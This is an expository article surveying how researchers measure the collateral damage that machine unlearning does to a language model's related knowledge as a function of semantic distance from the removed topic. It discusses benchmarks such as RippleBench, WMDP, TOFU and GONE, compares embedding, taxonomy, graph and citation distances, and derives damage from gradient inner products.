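# Measuring collateral damage as a function of semantic distance from removed knowledge

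## What a distance curve measures

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer has or shows specified knowledge. Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted text is too expensive to do on request, so researchers adjust the weights of the finished model instead. Unlearning can protect privacy, as when a private individual asks for the removal of facts about them that a model learned from the web. It can also prevent misuse, as when a developer wants a model that can help with a genetics course but not with a bioweapon.

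A model holds related knowledge in shared weights, so removing one subject tends to worsen its answers on others. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that loses virology and gets worse at questions about allergies. Collateral damage is this loss of performance on knowledge that nobody meant to remove. A damage curve plots the average loss against distance in meaning from the removed knowledge, to show how far the damage extends.

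### Terms and methods

An unlearning run starts from a forget set, the texts or questions that define what the model should lose. Most methods also need a retain set, the texts or questions that define what it should keep. Researchers use "retain set" both for data used during training to preserve performance and for data used only to test the model afterwards. A model may do well on the text it was trained to preserve and badly on a closely related subject, so it matters which kind of retain set a result is based on.

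The target is the topic or item to remove, and semantic distance is any number that grows as two topics become less related in meaning. Many such numbers are computed from embeddings, which are vectors that a model assigns to texts so that related texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

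For test questions, researchers usually measure damage by accuracy, and for plain text they often use perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens, and lower is better. The perplexity ratio is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

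Eight methods come up repeatedly in this literature:

- Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, raising the model's loss there.
- Gradient difference does the same while also keeping the loss low on a retain set used in training.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats forget-set answers as rejected answers, with a push that weakens as the model moves away from them.
- UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own output distribution with the score of the unwanted token turned down.
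- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the model's internal activations on forget-set text and holds them in place on harmless text.
- ELM (erasure of language memory) trains the model to respond on the target subject as a model ignorant of it would.
- Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, sends the internal states that go with unwanted topics off in unrelated directions.
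- TAR (tamper attack resistance) trains against a simulated adversary who tries to restore the knowledge by further fine-tuning.

Unlearning methods differ in strength as well as mechanism. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), for example, reports that gradient ascent acts more strongly on the targeted data than NPO does. A fair comparison of collateral damage therefore has to account for how much targeted knowledge each method removed.

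### One near score and one far score

The field's evaluation habits mostly date from two benchmarks published in early 2024. The first, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024), has 3,668 four-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Its stated goal for an unlearning method is to lower accuracy on these questions while preserving it on general tests, chiefly MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. This splits evaluation into near and far, with one score for the material to remove and one for general knowledge.

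Li and colleagues' results by subject give a good idea of how much the exam average can hide. The table shows their figures for CUT, the first form of the method that became RMU, as percent accuracy before and after unlearning on two models. Guessing would give 25.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
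| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

On the smaller model, virology fell to the level of guessing, but the score on the whole exam dropped only 1.5 points, which by itself would suggest a clean removal. On the larger model, computer security lost 38 points while the average moved by 3.9. Li and colleagues reported these losses as a fault of the method. Part of the cause was the retain set used in training. They chose Wikitext, a collection of general encyclopedia text, because the method worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. As a result, nothing in training helped preserve the model's knowledge of introductory virology.

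Even the subject breakdown has no data at most distances. It gives scores for virology and college biology but doesn't measure how far apart they are or what happened to the topics between them, such as immunology or vaccine trials. A smaller experiment in the same paper shows why it is unsafe to guess the missing values. Li and colleagues removed three academic subjects in turn from Zephyr-7B and tested closely related subjects each time. Removing physics lowered the model's mathematics score by 1.1 points, removing economics lowered econometrics by 8.8, and removing law lowered jurisprudence by 38.9. These losses differ by a factor of 35, even though all three pairs count as "closely related".

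The second benchmark, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to a curve. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each, and fine-tuned models on all the pairs. The models must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Maini and colleagues test the remaining knowledge on three sets, which they explicitly describe as levels of distance: the other invented authors, then real authors, then facts about the world.

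When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make Llama-2-7B forget 10 invented authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones dropped sharply for the remaining invented authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for world facts. These results form a three-point curve of damage against distance. Maini and colleagues then take three measures on each of the three groups and combine all nine numbers into a single utility score, using a harmonic mean. The harmonic mean falls steeply if any one group collapses, but it doesn't show which one.

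There are also only three groups, and they have no numerical distances assigned to them. An invented author who shares a birthplace and a genre with a forgotten one counts the same as an invented author who shares neither. No group covers publishers, literary prizes or the history of the novel, which would fall somewhere between real authors and world facts. The model also learned the invented authors during a short fine-tuning run and the rest during its original training, so some of the gap between the first group and the other two may come from this difference in training rather than semantic distance.

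Both designs date from 2024, but the practice of reporting two scores has continued. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) judges a new method by its accuracy on WMDP against its average accuracy on MMLU, with Wikitext as the retain set in training. Rinberg and colleagues object that the forget questions and the retain questions come from entirely different distributions, and that researchers seldom specify how much the two overlap. A small drop on MMLU may therefore mean that the method is precise, or only that MMLU contains few questions near the target.

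### The curve in symbols

Rinberg and colleagues replace the two categories with a function. Its first ingredient is the loss on a single topic, which they call the knowledge-delta. Let U be a measure of performance, such as the share of questions answered correctly, and let c be a topic. Then

Δ(c) = U(original, c) − U(changed, c),

where "original" and "changed" stand for the model before and after unlearning. If accuracy on questions about herd immunity goes from 70% to 61%, the knowledge-delta for herd immunity is 9 points. A negative value means that the model improved.

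The second ingredient is a distance d from the target to every other topic in some pool K. The definition asks very little of d. It must not be negative, but it need not be symmetric, and it need not obey the triangle inequality (the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct way). The damage curve is then the average knowledge-delta at each distance:

R(x) = the mean of Δ(c′) over all topics c′ in K for which d(target, c′) = x.

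Rinberg and colleagues call R the ripple effect and its plot a ripple curve. Their printed formula sets this average equal to a plain sum over the topics. A sum would make the damage grow with the number of topics at a given distance, but their wording makes clear that they mean the average.

The curve depends on the two models and the target, and also on the choice of topic pool, performance measure and distance measure. In *RippleBench*, the topic pool is English Wikipedia, and performance is accuracy on multiple-choice questions that a language model writes from Wikipedia articles. When the target is the influenza B virus, influenza A is close, herd immunity is farther away, and Berkeley DB, which is database software, is farther still.

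An invented example shows why the extra points are useful. Two methods remove the target equally well, and the surviving topics are sorted into five bins from nearest to farthest, with the same number of questions in each. The figures are accuracy losses in percentage points.

| | Nearest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Farthest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Method B | 12 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 7.8 |

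B does about twice as much damage as A, but a test of only the nearest and farthest bins would not show the difference, because both lower accuracy by 12 percentage points in the nearest bin and 1 point in the farthest. With 1,000 questions in each bin, the model loses 190 correct answers under A and 390 under B, and the whole difference is in the three untested bins. If the target is a family of viruses, those bins might hold immunology, hospital hygiene and general biochemistry, where a medical student would notice the damage.

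The average alone is not enough either. A third method that lost 3.8 points in every bin would tie with A, even though it would do little damage to the neighbours and nearly four times as much as A in the farthest bin. The far floor is the loss that remains at the largest distances measured, which is 1 point for both A and B. It can show that a model has become slightly worse at everything.

The curve's ideal shape is less settled than its definition. Rinberg and colleagues take it as broadly agreed that the loss should be large close to the target and small far away, but they leave the shape in between as an open question. It is hard to settle partly because some of the loss near the target is deliberate. To avoid writing down truly dangerous facts, Li and colleagues wrote questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of those facts, so a method that lowers accuracy on these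 questions is working as intended. The curve gives the loss at each distance, but someone still has to decide, preferably before seeing the results, at which distance the loss stops being wanted.

### Where the word "ripple" comes from

Unlearning research took the phrase "ripple effect" from knowledge editing, the attempt to change single facts in a model. The concern there was nearly the opposite, that related facts would stay the same when they should change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts that a model must add, alter or delete to match the world after the edit. For example, if an edit moves Lionel Messi to a new team, his league and country of residence may have to change too.

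The RippleEdits benchmark holds about 5,000 edits with test questions under six criteria. Four criteria check that the consequences of an edit follow. For example, after an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, that person should also have Prince as a sibling, and the relation should hold under Prince's full name. The other two check that other facts stay the same, such as who his mother and existing sister are. All the tests stay within two steps of the edited fact in a graph of facts, and they rely on rules and templates written by hand for a fixed list of relations.

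The editing methods that Cohen and colleagues tried usually changed the one fact but often missed what followed from it, so for them the typical failure is a ripple that is too small. Later work on editing broadened the term. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) applies it mainly to unwanted side effects and traces them to correlations in the model's internal space, while *ChainEdit* (2025) distinguishes the spread that an editor wants from harmful effects on irrelevant knowledge. In unlearning, a ripple is usually a harmful effect to be kept small.

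Rinberg and colleagues broaden the sense of "ripple" again by dropping the requirement of a logical link. A flu vaccine and a COVID vaccine are close in meaning even if no stated relation joins them, so damage to knowledge of one after removing knowledge of the other counts as a ripple. This lets software build tests for thousands of topics without anyone writing rules. However, the logical rules in RippleEdits determine whether a given fact should change, while closeness in meaning only determines the fact's position on the horizontal axis, which depends entirely on how one measures closeness.

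## Choosing a distance: text embeddings, taxonomies, knowledge graphs and citations

A researcher can compute the distances on the horizontal axis of a damage curve from records outside the model, such as encyclopedia articles, subject trees, fact databases and reference lists, or from the model's own gradients and internal representations. Outside records let the researcher fix the distances before unlearning begins and use the same axis for every method and model. However, two topics that look unrelated in these records may still share weights in the model. Different records can also give different distances for the same pair of topics. For example, a paper on the statistics of clinical trials may be one citation away from a vaccine study but belong to a different branch of any library catalogue.

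### Embeddings

Embeddings need the least preparation, because they work on any two texts. An embedding model turns the text about the target into a vector u and the text about a test topic into a vector v. Their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and |u| is the length of u. The distance is 1 − cos(u, v). If the target has the vector (3, 4) and a test topic has (4, 3), the product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is 0.04. A topic at (4, −3) has similarity 0 and distance 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but the arithmetic is the same.

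Cosine distance violates the triangle inequality. For three vectors at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each neighbouring pair is 0.29 apart, but the outer two are 1.00 apart, more than the sum of the two smaller distances. This doesn't affect a damage curve, which uses only distances from the target, but it does mean that two topics close to the target aren't necessarily close to each other.

Embedding similarity has no fixed scale. Embedding models tend to crowd all texts into a narrow range of directions, so two unrelated articles might have a similarity of 0.5 in one model and 0.7 in another. A cutoff that works for one model therefore means little for another. Similarity also depends on which text is embedded, since a title, a whole article and a single test question about the same topic all give different vectors.

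Retrieval rank avoids the problem of units. The researcher sorts all topics by their similarity to the target and uses each topic's position in the list as its distance. Rinberg and colleagues first had a language model reduce each of the 1,273 biosecurity questions in WMDP to a topic name, usually one to three words long, which gave 584 distinct topics. They then embedded the articles of English Wikipedia with bge-base, a general-purpose embedding model, and retrieved the 1,000 nearest articles for each topic. For the influenza B virus, they describe the resulting list in six bands, which they offer as a mental model and not as sharp boundaries:

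| Rank | Kind of topic | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Nearly the same topic | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Closely connected | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Biologically related | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Same field | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | General biomedicine | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| 500 and above | Unrelated | Berkeley DB, lists of films |

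Other targets would need different boundaries, because how closely an article at a given rank relates to the target depends on how densely Wikipedia covers the field. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an article at rank 400 for influenza may be closely related, whereas for the Hadza people of Tanzania, articles may already be off topic at rank 50. Averaging the two targets at rank 50 would combine articles closely related to influenza with articles that have little to do with the Hadza.

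Uneven density also makes rank asymmetric. Suppose four topics lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 3, C at 3.5 and D at 4. B is the nearest topic to A, so its rank from A is 1. But C and D are both closer to B than A is, so A's rank from B is 3. The rank distance between A and B therefore depends on which is the target.

Words with several meanings cause a different error. Agent Orange is a herbicide used by the US military, but also a punk band. Rinberg and colleagues found an album called *Agent Orange* at rank 1, and the word, the fruit and the colour orange were all in the top seven. Only one of those seven articles, on the military's "rainbow herbicides", was plainly about the same subject. A short name gives an embedding model little context for telling the senses apart, so embedding an article about the target instead would probably help. Rinberg and colleagues reviewed their matches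 by hand and judged fewer than 1% of them surprising.

Articles at the far end of the influenza list may not be close to influenza in meaning, a doubt this review does not settle. English Wikipedia has roughly seven million articles, so the first 1,000 neighbours are the nearest 0.014% of them. It surely has more than 500 articles on viruses and infectious disease, yet the list for influenza B includes an article on a piece of database software. Articles about lists and databases also turn up for anthrax and for aerosol science. A likely cause is hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be near neighbours of many others.

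Hubs can still serve as unrelated material, but many targets then share the same far topics, which makes the far floor less certain than the number of questions suggests. The dataset has about 353,000 distinct questions at five per topic, or roughly 70,000 topics. These fill 584 lists of 1,000 topics each, so the average topic appears about eight times overall. Much of this sharing is natural, since the targets are related.

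### Do people agree with the ranking?

Rinberg and colleagues checked the ranking against the judgments of paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They showed workers a base topic and two of its neighbours from different rank ranges and asked which neighbour was more closely related to it. Workers could also answer that the two were equally related or that they didn't know. Some of the topics came from the easier part of the biology benchmark, and the rest came from a parallel set built around 100 familiar topics, such as photosynthesis and World War II.

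When one neighbour came from the first ten ranks and the other from far down the list, workers agreed with the ranking in 85–97% of cases. When both were far down, for example one from ranks 100–250 and one from ranks 500–1,000, agreement fell to about 50%, the rate expected by chance. Over all pairs, workers picked the higher-ranked topic in 62% of answers on biology and 43% on the familiar topics, but many of the remaining answers were "equal" or "don't know". Among workers who chose one of the two topics, agreement was 81% on biology and 71% on the familiar topics.

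These results support using wide bins rather than single ranks, as Rinberg and colleagues conclude. They give less support to the outer bands of the influenza table. If ranks 100–250 hold virology and ranks above 500 hold unrelated material, someone who knows the subject should find the choice easy. The workers may not have recognized the topics, which Rinberg and colleagues mention as a reason for the many "don't know" answers. Or rank may have little to do with meaning beyond the first hundred places. Repeating the test with biologists as judges would help decide between these explanations.

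Rank also stretches the part of the axis near the target. In a field with many similar articles, two with similarities of 0.90 and 0.89 might be thirty places apart. The revised version of *RippleBench* plots its main curves against cosine similarity and repeats them against rank. Rinberg and colleagues report that the unlearning methods keep the same order on both axes, but that the jump in accuracy between the original WMDP questions and those on the nearest topics looks larger on the rank axis.

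Using cosine doesn't fully solve the problem, because the topics on both axes come from lists that stop at 1,000 articles. In a crowded field, the last article on the list may still be quite similar to the target, so that target contributes no data to the far end of a cosine axis. Targets from thinly covered fields then dominate that end, and the curve may change partly because different targets are being averaged. A researcher can avoid this by sampling test topics at every level of similarity for each target instead of taking the nearest 1,000.

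### Distance between sets of texts

Some forget sets are collections of documents with no single topic name. A researcher can then average the vectors of all the documents to get the centroid of the set, and do the same for each set of test material. The distance between a forget set F and a test set T is

1 − cos(m(F), m(T)),

where m stands for the average vector. This gives one number for a pair of datasets, such as a corpus of virology papers and a cardiology exam.

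The average works well when each set covers one compact subject, but it can go badly wrong when the forget set covers two. Suppose the removed topics have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their centroid is (0.5, 0.5). A test topic at (1, 1) points in the same direction as the centroid and gets distance 0, although its similarity to either removed topic is only 0.71. A test topic identical to the first removed topic gets a distance of 0.29, so the centroid measure places it farther from the forget set than a topic that was not removed.

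Measuring distance to the nearest item in the forget set corrects this, since the identical topic then gets distance 0 and the one in between gets 0.29. But a single stray document in the forget set can then make an unrelated subject look close. Averaging the distances to the few nearest items is a reasonable compromise. Comparing this average with the centroid distance shows whether the forget set covers more than one subject.

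### Taxonomies

A taxonomy is a tree of subjects in which every entry except the root has one broader parent. Its distances come from people's decisions about what belongs together, so they don't depend on an embedding model. This small invented tree gives the depth of each entry in brackets, counting the root as 1:

- Science (1)
  - Biology (2)
    - Virology (3)
      - Influenza viruses (4)
        - Influenza A (5)
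        - Influenza B (5)
      - Rhinovirus (4)
    - Immunology (3)
      - Allergy (4)
  - Computing (2)
    - Database software (3)
      - Berkeley DB (4)

Path length is the number of links on the shortest path between two entries. The path from influenza B to influenza A goes up one link and down one, so its length is 2. The path from influenza B to allergy goes up three links to biology and down two, so its length is 5.

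The trouble with path length is that a link near the root covers far more ground than a link near the leaves. Biology and computing are also two links apart in this tree, the same as influenza A and influenza B. Zhibiao Wu and Martha Palmer proposed a similarity measure in 1994 that takes depth into account. If s is the deepest ancestor that entries a and b share, the Wu–Palmer similarity is

2 × depth(s) / (depth(a) + depth(b)),

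and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. For influenza A and B the shared ancestor has depth 4, so the similarity is 8/10 = 0.80. For biology and computing it is 2/4 = 0.50. The table gives both measures from influenza B to four other entries.

| Topic | Path length | Wu–Palmer similarity | Wu–Palmer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza A | 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Rhinovirus | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
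| Allergy | 5 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Berkeley DB | 7 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

Both measures depend on how finely the tree's editors divided each field. If they insert a level for the virus family between virology and the influenza viruses, the path from influenza B to rhinovirus grows from 3 to 4 and the Wu–Palmer similarity drops from 0.67 to 0.60, even though the two viruses are no less related. This resembles the density problem with rank, and it makes comparisons between well-studied and neglected fields unreliable.

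A more serious problem for damage curves is that a taxonomy groups things by kind. Flu vaccines belong under medicine or pharmacology, so the tree may place them farther from the flu virus than it places rhinovirus. But texts about flu vaccines constantly mention the virus, and a model that loses one subject could easily get worse at the other. An embedding would probably put the vaccine close to the virus. Topics that are close by embedding but far by taxonomy can therefore help test which kind of relatedness the damage follows.

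Wikipedia already sorts its articles into categories, but these don't form a tree. Articles have several categories, categories can have several parents, and some chains of categories form loops. The shortest path between two articles may also pass through an uninformative category, such as the one for people born in a particular year. Researchers who use these categories have to either prune them first or sort articles into a few broad subjects, which loses the finer distances.

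Broad subject labels are the coarsest form of taxonomy. A study could count the target's own subject as step 0, neighbouring subjects as step 1 and everything else as step 2. Test questions often have such labels already, as in MMLU, and readers understand them without explanation. However, the steps are very uneven. Li and colleagues found widely different losses in mathematics, econometrics and jurisprudence, but all three subjects would fall on step 1. Labels work better as a check on another distance, for example to compare biology and non-biology questions at the same cosine similarity.

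### Knowledge graphs and hyperlinks

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Einstein, won, Nobel Prize). Subjects and objects are the points of the graph, and relations are the links between them. The usual distance between two points is the smallest number of links, or hops, needed to get from one to the other. Every link is a stated fact, so each step can be explained, unlike a distance between embeddings.

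Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, used hops to design an unlearning benchmark. They drew facts from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, and from ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense relations, then generated several kinds of questions for each fact to be removed. The questions that take two or three hops test whether the removed fact leaks, so a wrong answer counts as a success rather than as collateral damage. For example, if the model has lost the fact that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, it should also fail to name him when asked which physicist who developed relativity won one.

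Damage can be detected only through questions about retained facts, and Dahal and colleagues restrict which facts qualify. A retained fact has the same subject as the removed one, but its relation must come from a different family, and its object must be more than three hops from the removed object. If the removed fact is Einstein's Nobel Prize, his place of birth could stay in the test, but a fact about where he received an award could not. They enforce the distance requirement by searching the graph to a depth of three. These restrictions are meant to prevent the model from working out the removed fact from a retained one.

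The two objects are linked to the same subject, so a path through that subject connects them in two hops. For example, Einstein connects his birthplace to his prize. The objects can be more than three hops apart, as the rule requires, only if the search leaves out the shared subject or follows links in only one direction. A retained fact in this benchmark is thus as close as possible to the target when measured between subjects, but far away when measured between objects. Reports of hop distances between whole facts therefore need to state which ends of the facts the hops connect.

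The rule also leaves out the middle of the curve, since it excludes every retained fact whose object is one, two or three hops away. Results from Dahal and colleagues suggest that this omission matters. Their method, NEDS, combines NPO on the target with training that preserves about ten related facts. On Mistral-7B, the retained facts appeared to be very well preserved, as their score for overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.65 before unlearning to 0.84 afterwards. On Llama-3-8B, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.70.

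Dahal and colleagues also tried NEDS on RWKU, a 2024 benchmark about 200 real-world entities, with separate questions about each target's neighbours. The score on neighbours fell from 90.7 to 57.7 under NEDS, while gradient ascent left it at 85.3 and NPO at 86.7. They attribute the loss to neighbours whose meaning is entangled with the target's. Part of the difference may come from the training, because the RWKU runs used a retain set drawn from tests of general ability. Even so, a benchmark with only distant retained facts could not have detected such a loss.

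Damage varied even among the facts that passed the rule. Dahal and colleagues sorted the retained facts by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to those of the removed facts, using cosine similarity. After unlearning, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.85 in the least similar quarter (average similarity 0.48) and 0.75 in the most similar quarter (average 0.61). The comparison includes only values after unlearning, so some of the gap may have existed before. It still suggests that "more than three hops" is too broad a category to treat as a single distance.

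Hop counts also understate semantic distance when a path passes through a node with many links. One chain in the benchmark leads from a film to its director, then to the director's country, then to that country's capital. Paris is therefore three hops from every film by a French director, although knowing about one such film has little to do with knowing about Paris. A researcher can reduce this effect by counting steps through heavily linked nodes as longer. The type of relation also matters. ConceptNet's relations, such as what an object is used for, often have several correct answers, so Dahal and colleagues report their main graph-based measures on Wikidata alone.

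Hyperlinks between Wikipedia articles form a simpler graph without named relations. *OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) used this graph to find neighbours for 20 famous people whose facts a model should forget. For each target person, it took the people whose articles linked to the target's article and received a link back, then kept the ten whose articles had the most views in the previous three years. The lists overlapped, so they contained 144 different people rather than 200.

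Requiring links in both directions is a sensible filter, because a biography may link to a birthplace or a date that has little to do with the person, but those articles seldom link back. The other two conditions narrow the test considerably. All neighbours are people, so the results don't measure damage to knowledge of a target's books, films, companies or home town. The neighbours are also much-viewed, so a model has probably seen many texts about them, and its knowledge of obscure neighbours may be easier to damage.

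Choi and colleagues used most of the neighbour questions in training and kept a tenth for the final test. They found that including neighbours in the training retain set was critical for helping the model distinguish what to keep from what to forget. But their main retention score is a harmonic mean that combines the neighbours with general instruction data, so it doesn't show retention at each distance. Reporting the two separately, and adding articles two or three links away, would give a short curve of retention against distance. The number of articles grows very quickly with each link, however, so most of Wikipedia would fall at only a few distances.

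### Citations

For scientific knowledge, reference lists provide a graph that already exists. They allow at least three measures of closeness. The first is the number of hops between two papers along citations in either direction. The second is the number of references that two papers share, which librarians call bibliographic coupling. The third, co-citation, is the number of later papers that cite both. Shared references and co-citations measure similarity, so a researcher has to turn them around to get a distance. For shared references, one option is

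1 − (references in both lists) / (references in either list).

Five invented papers show how far these measures can disagree:

- Paper A, the target, reports a flu vaccine trial and cites C and D.
- Paper B reports another flu vaccine trial from the same year and also cites C and D.
- Paper C introduces a statistical test and cites none of the others.
- Paper D reports an older vaccine trial and cites none of the others.
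- Paper E is a recent review of vaccine trials that cites A and D.

| Paper | Hops from A | References shared with A | Papers citing it together with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (similar trial) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C (statistical test) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D (older trial) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E (review) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

B is the closest paper to A in subject. Its references are identical to A's, so the formula gives it a distance of 0, but it is the farthest of the four in hops. The statistical test is one hop from A only because A used it, and it would be one hop from any other study that used it. Co-citation identifies the older trial as close to A but misses B, because nobody has yet cited A and B together.

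Shared references can be counted as soon as both papers are published, and the count doesn't change afterwards. Co-citations accumulate over the years, so they are more informative for old papers and useless for new ones. All three measures apply only to papers, while much of a model's scientific knowledge comes from textbooks, encyclopedias and web pages that cite nothing. To place a topic such as herd immunity on a citation axis, a researcher would first have to choose papers to represent it.

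Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark with retain sets at two citation distances. They tried to remove individual claims from papers in computer science and medicine, as well as claims from papers that journals later retracted. One retain set has questions about background details in the same paper (zero hops), and the other has questions about claims in a paper that the first one cites (one hop). They also tested the models on MMLU and other general exams.

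The table compares the losses for the computer science papers, in percentage points. Each loss is the drop in the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, or in accuracy for MMLU. Unlike NPO, gradient difference also trained on retained material.

| Model and method | Removed claims | Same paper | Cited paper | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, gradient difference | 36.0 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
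| OLMo-3-7B, NPO | 20.7 | 6.5 | 17.9 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient difference | 19.6 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 29.9 | 6.2 | 21.3 | 0.5 |

Only the first row shows the expected pattern, a loss that shrinks at each step. In the other three, the loss was larger on the cited paper than on the rest of the paper that contained the removed claim. These results don't establish that damage grows with citation distance, because the questions also differ in format and content. About 24% of the questions on cited papers are fill-in-the-blank, compared with 3% of those on the same paper, and Paul and colleagues found that the loss of retained knowledge was greatest in this format. The cited-paper questions are also about claims, like the removed material, while the same-paper questions are about context.

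The choice of cited paper mixes citation distance with embedding distance. From each reference list, Paul and colleagues took the paper with the most similar embedding, using SPECTER2, an embedding model for scientific documents. This excluded less similar references, such as the statistical test in the invented example. They also checked whether the retained questions overlapped with the removed ones, and found no pair with a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more. But they didn't compare each paper with its own matching cited paper, where an overlap would be most likely.

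The study also uses citation counts as a rough measure of how widely a paper's ideas appear in the training data, not as a distance. Paul and colleagues wrote two sets of differently worded questions about the same claims and trained the model to forget one set. For some papers the model then failed on the other set too, and for others it didn't. To explain the difference, they took citation counts from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. They also computed a "connected" count, which adds the citations of every paper that cites the first one. In the invented example, paper D has three citations. One of the citing papers, A, has one citation of its own, so D's connected count is 4.

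In most of Paul and colleagues' comparisons, the papers forgotten under both wordings had lower citation counts than those forgotten under only one. They infer that the model holds rarely cited claims in fewer places, so that one round of training can remove them more completely. This is plausible, but a citation count describes a single paper, so it cannot measure the distance between two. The effect is also not collateral damage, because the second set of questions covers claims that the model was supposed to forget. Citation counts would be most useful as a second variable in a damage curve. Little-cited topics may be damaged more than famous ones at the same distance from the target, and a curve that ignores this could confuse the effect of obscurity with that of closeness.

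Paul and colleagues do not plot damage against citation distance, and neither do the other unlearning studies described above. Semantic Scholar already supplies the citation graph needed for such a plot. Researchers could start by sampling, for each target paper, other papers one, two and three hops away and at several levels of shared references, then writing questions in the same mix of formats for all the papers.

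### Picking a measure

For most broad topics, cosine similarity over encyclopedia articles is a sensible main axis, because it covers nearly any subject and allows wide or narrow bins. Adding a second, different kind of distance makes the result much easier to trust. If damage decreases with both cosine distance and taxonomic distance, the decline probably doesn't come from a quirk of the embedding model. If it decreases with only one, the topics on which the two distances disagree are worth examining. Choosing both distances before seeing the results removes the temptation to keep whichever gives the smoother curve.

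| Distance | When to use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Broad topics with a text for each | Values from different embedding models are not comparable |
| Retrieval rank | Picking neighbours for a target, in wide bins | Dense and sparse fields get the same ranks for different degrees of closeness |
| Centroid | Comparing whole datasets on one compact subject each | A mixed set has an average that resembles none of its members |
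| Nearest item | Forget sets that cover several subjects | One stray document can make a distant subject look close |
| Path length or Wu–Palmer | Fields with a careful, even classification | Things used together may be in different branches |
| Subject labels | A quick check on existing exams | Each step covers very different degrees of relatedness |
| Graph hops | Single facts about people, places and works | Popular points make unrelated facts look close |
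| Mutual hyperlinks | Finding immediate neighbours of a person or thing | Few usable steps beyond the first |
| Shared references | Scientific papers, including recent ones | Common methods papers link unrelated studies |
| Co-citation | Older, well-cited papers | New papers have no data |

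## Distances taken from the model: why removal harms related knowledge

Distances based on embeddings, taxonomies or citations are calculated without reference to the model being edited, so they can't explain why removing one topic should harm another. The explanation has to come from the weights that related topics share. A short calculation using those weights gives both the size of the damage and a distance based on the model itself.

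### One step of gradient ascent

Let L(f) be the model's loss on a forget example f, and L(q) its loss on some other example q, such as a question about a neighbouring topic. The gradient g(f) is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which L(f) rises as that weight increases. Gradient ascent adds a small multiple of this list to the weights:

new weights = old weights + η g(f),

where the step size η is a small positive number. When the weights change slightly, L(q) changes by the sum, over all weights, of each weight's change times the slope of L(q) in that weight. The changes are η g(f) and the slopes are g(q), so

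change in L(q) ≈ η g(q) · g(f).

The error of this approximation shrinks with the square of η. Setting q = f shows that the loss on f rises by about η |g(f)|².

In a toy model with three weights, a step size of 0.01 and g(f) = (2, 1, 0), one step raises the loss on f by 0.05. The loss on a question with gradient (1, 2, 0) rises nearly as much, by 0.04. The loss on a question with gradient (0, 0, 3) doesn't change, however close the question is to f in meaning, because the question relies on a weight that f doesn't use. The loss on a question with gradient (−1, 0, 1) falls by 0.02.

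The inner product of two gradients therefore measures closeness, and a large one means that harming f also harms q. Dividing by the lengths of both gradients gives a cosine similarity, but this discards the lengths, which are useful. A question that the model answers with near certainty has a short gradient, so removing f harms it little at first, even if its gradient points the same way as g(f). This is one reason to expect famous facts to survive better than obscure ones at the same distance.

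The same calculation applies to the retain set. A training step that lowers the loss on a retained text r changes L(q) by about −η g(q) · g(r), so r protects q only if their gradients point in similar directions. This may be why general encyclopedia text protected virology poorly in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

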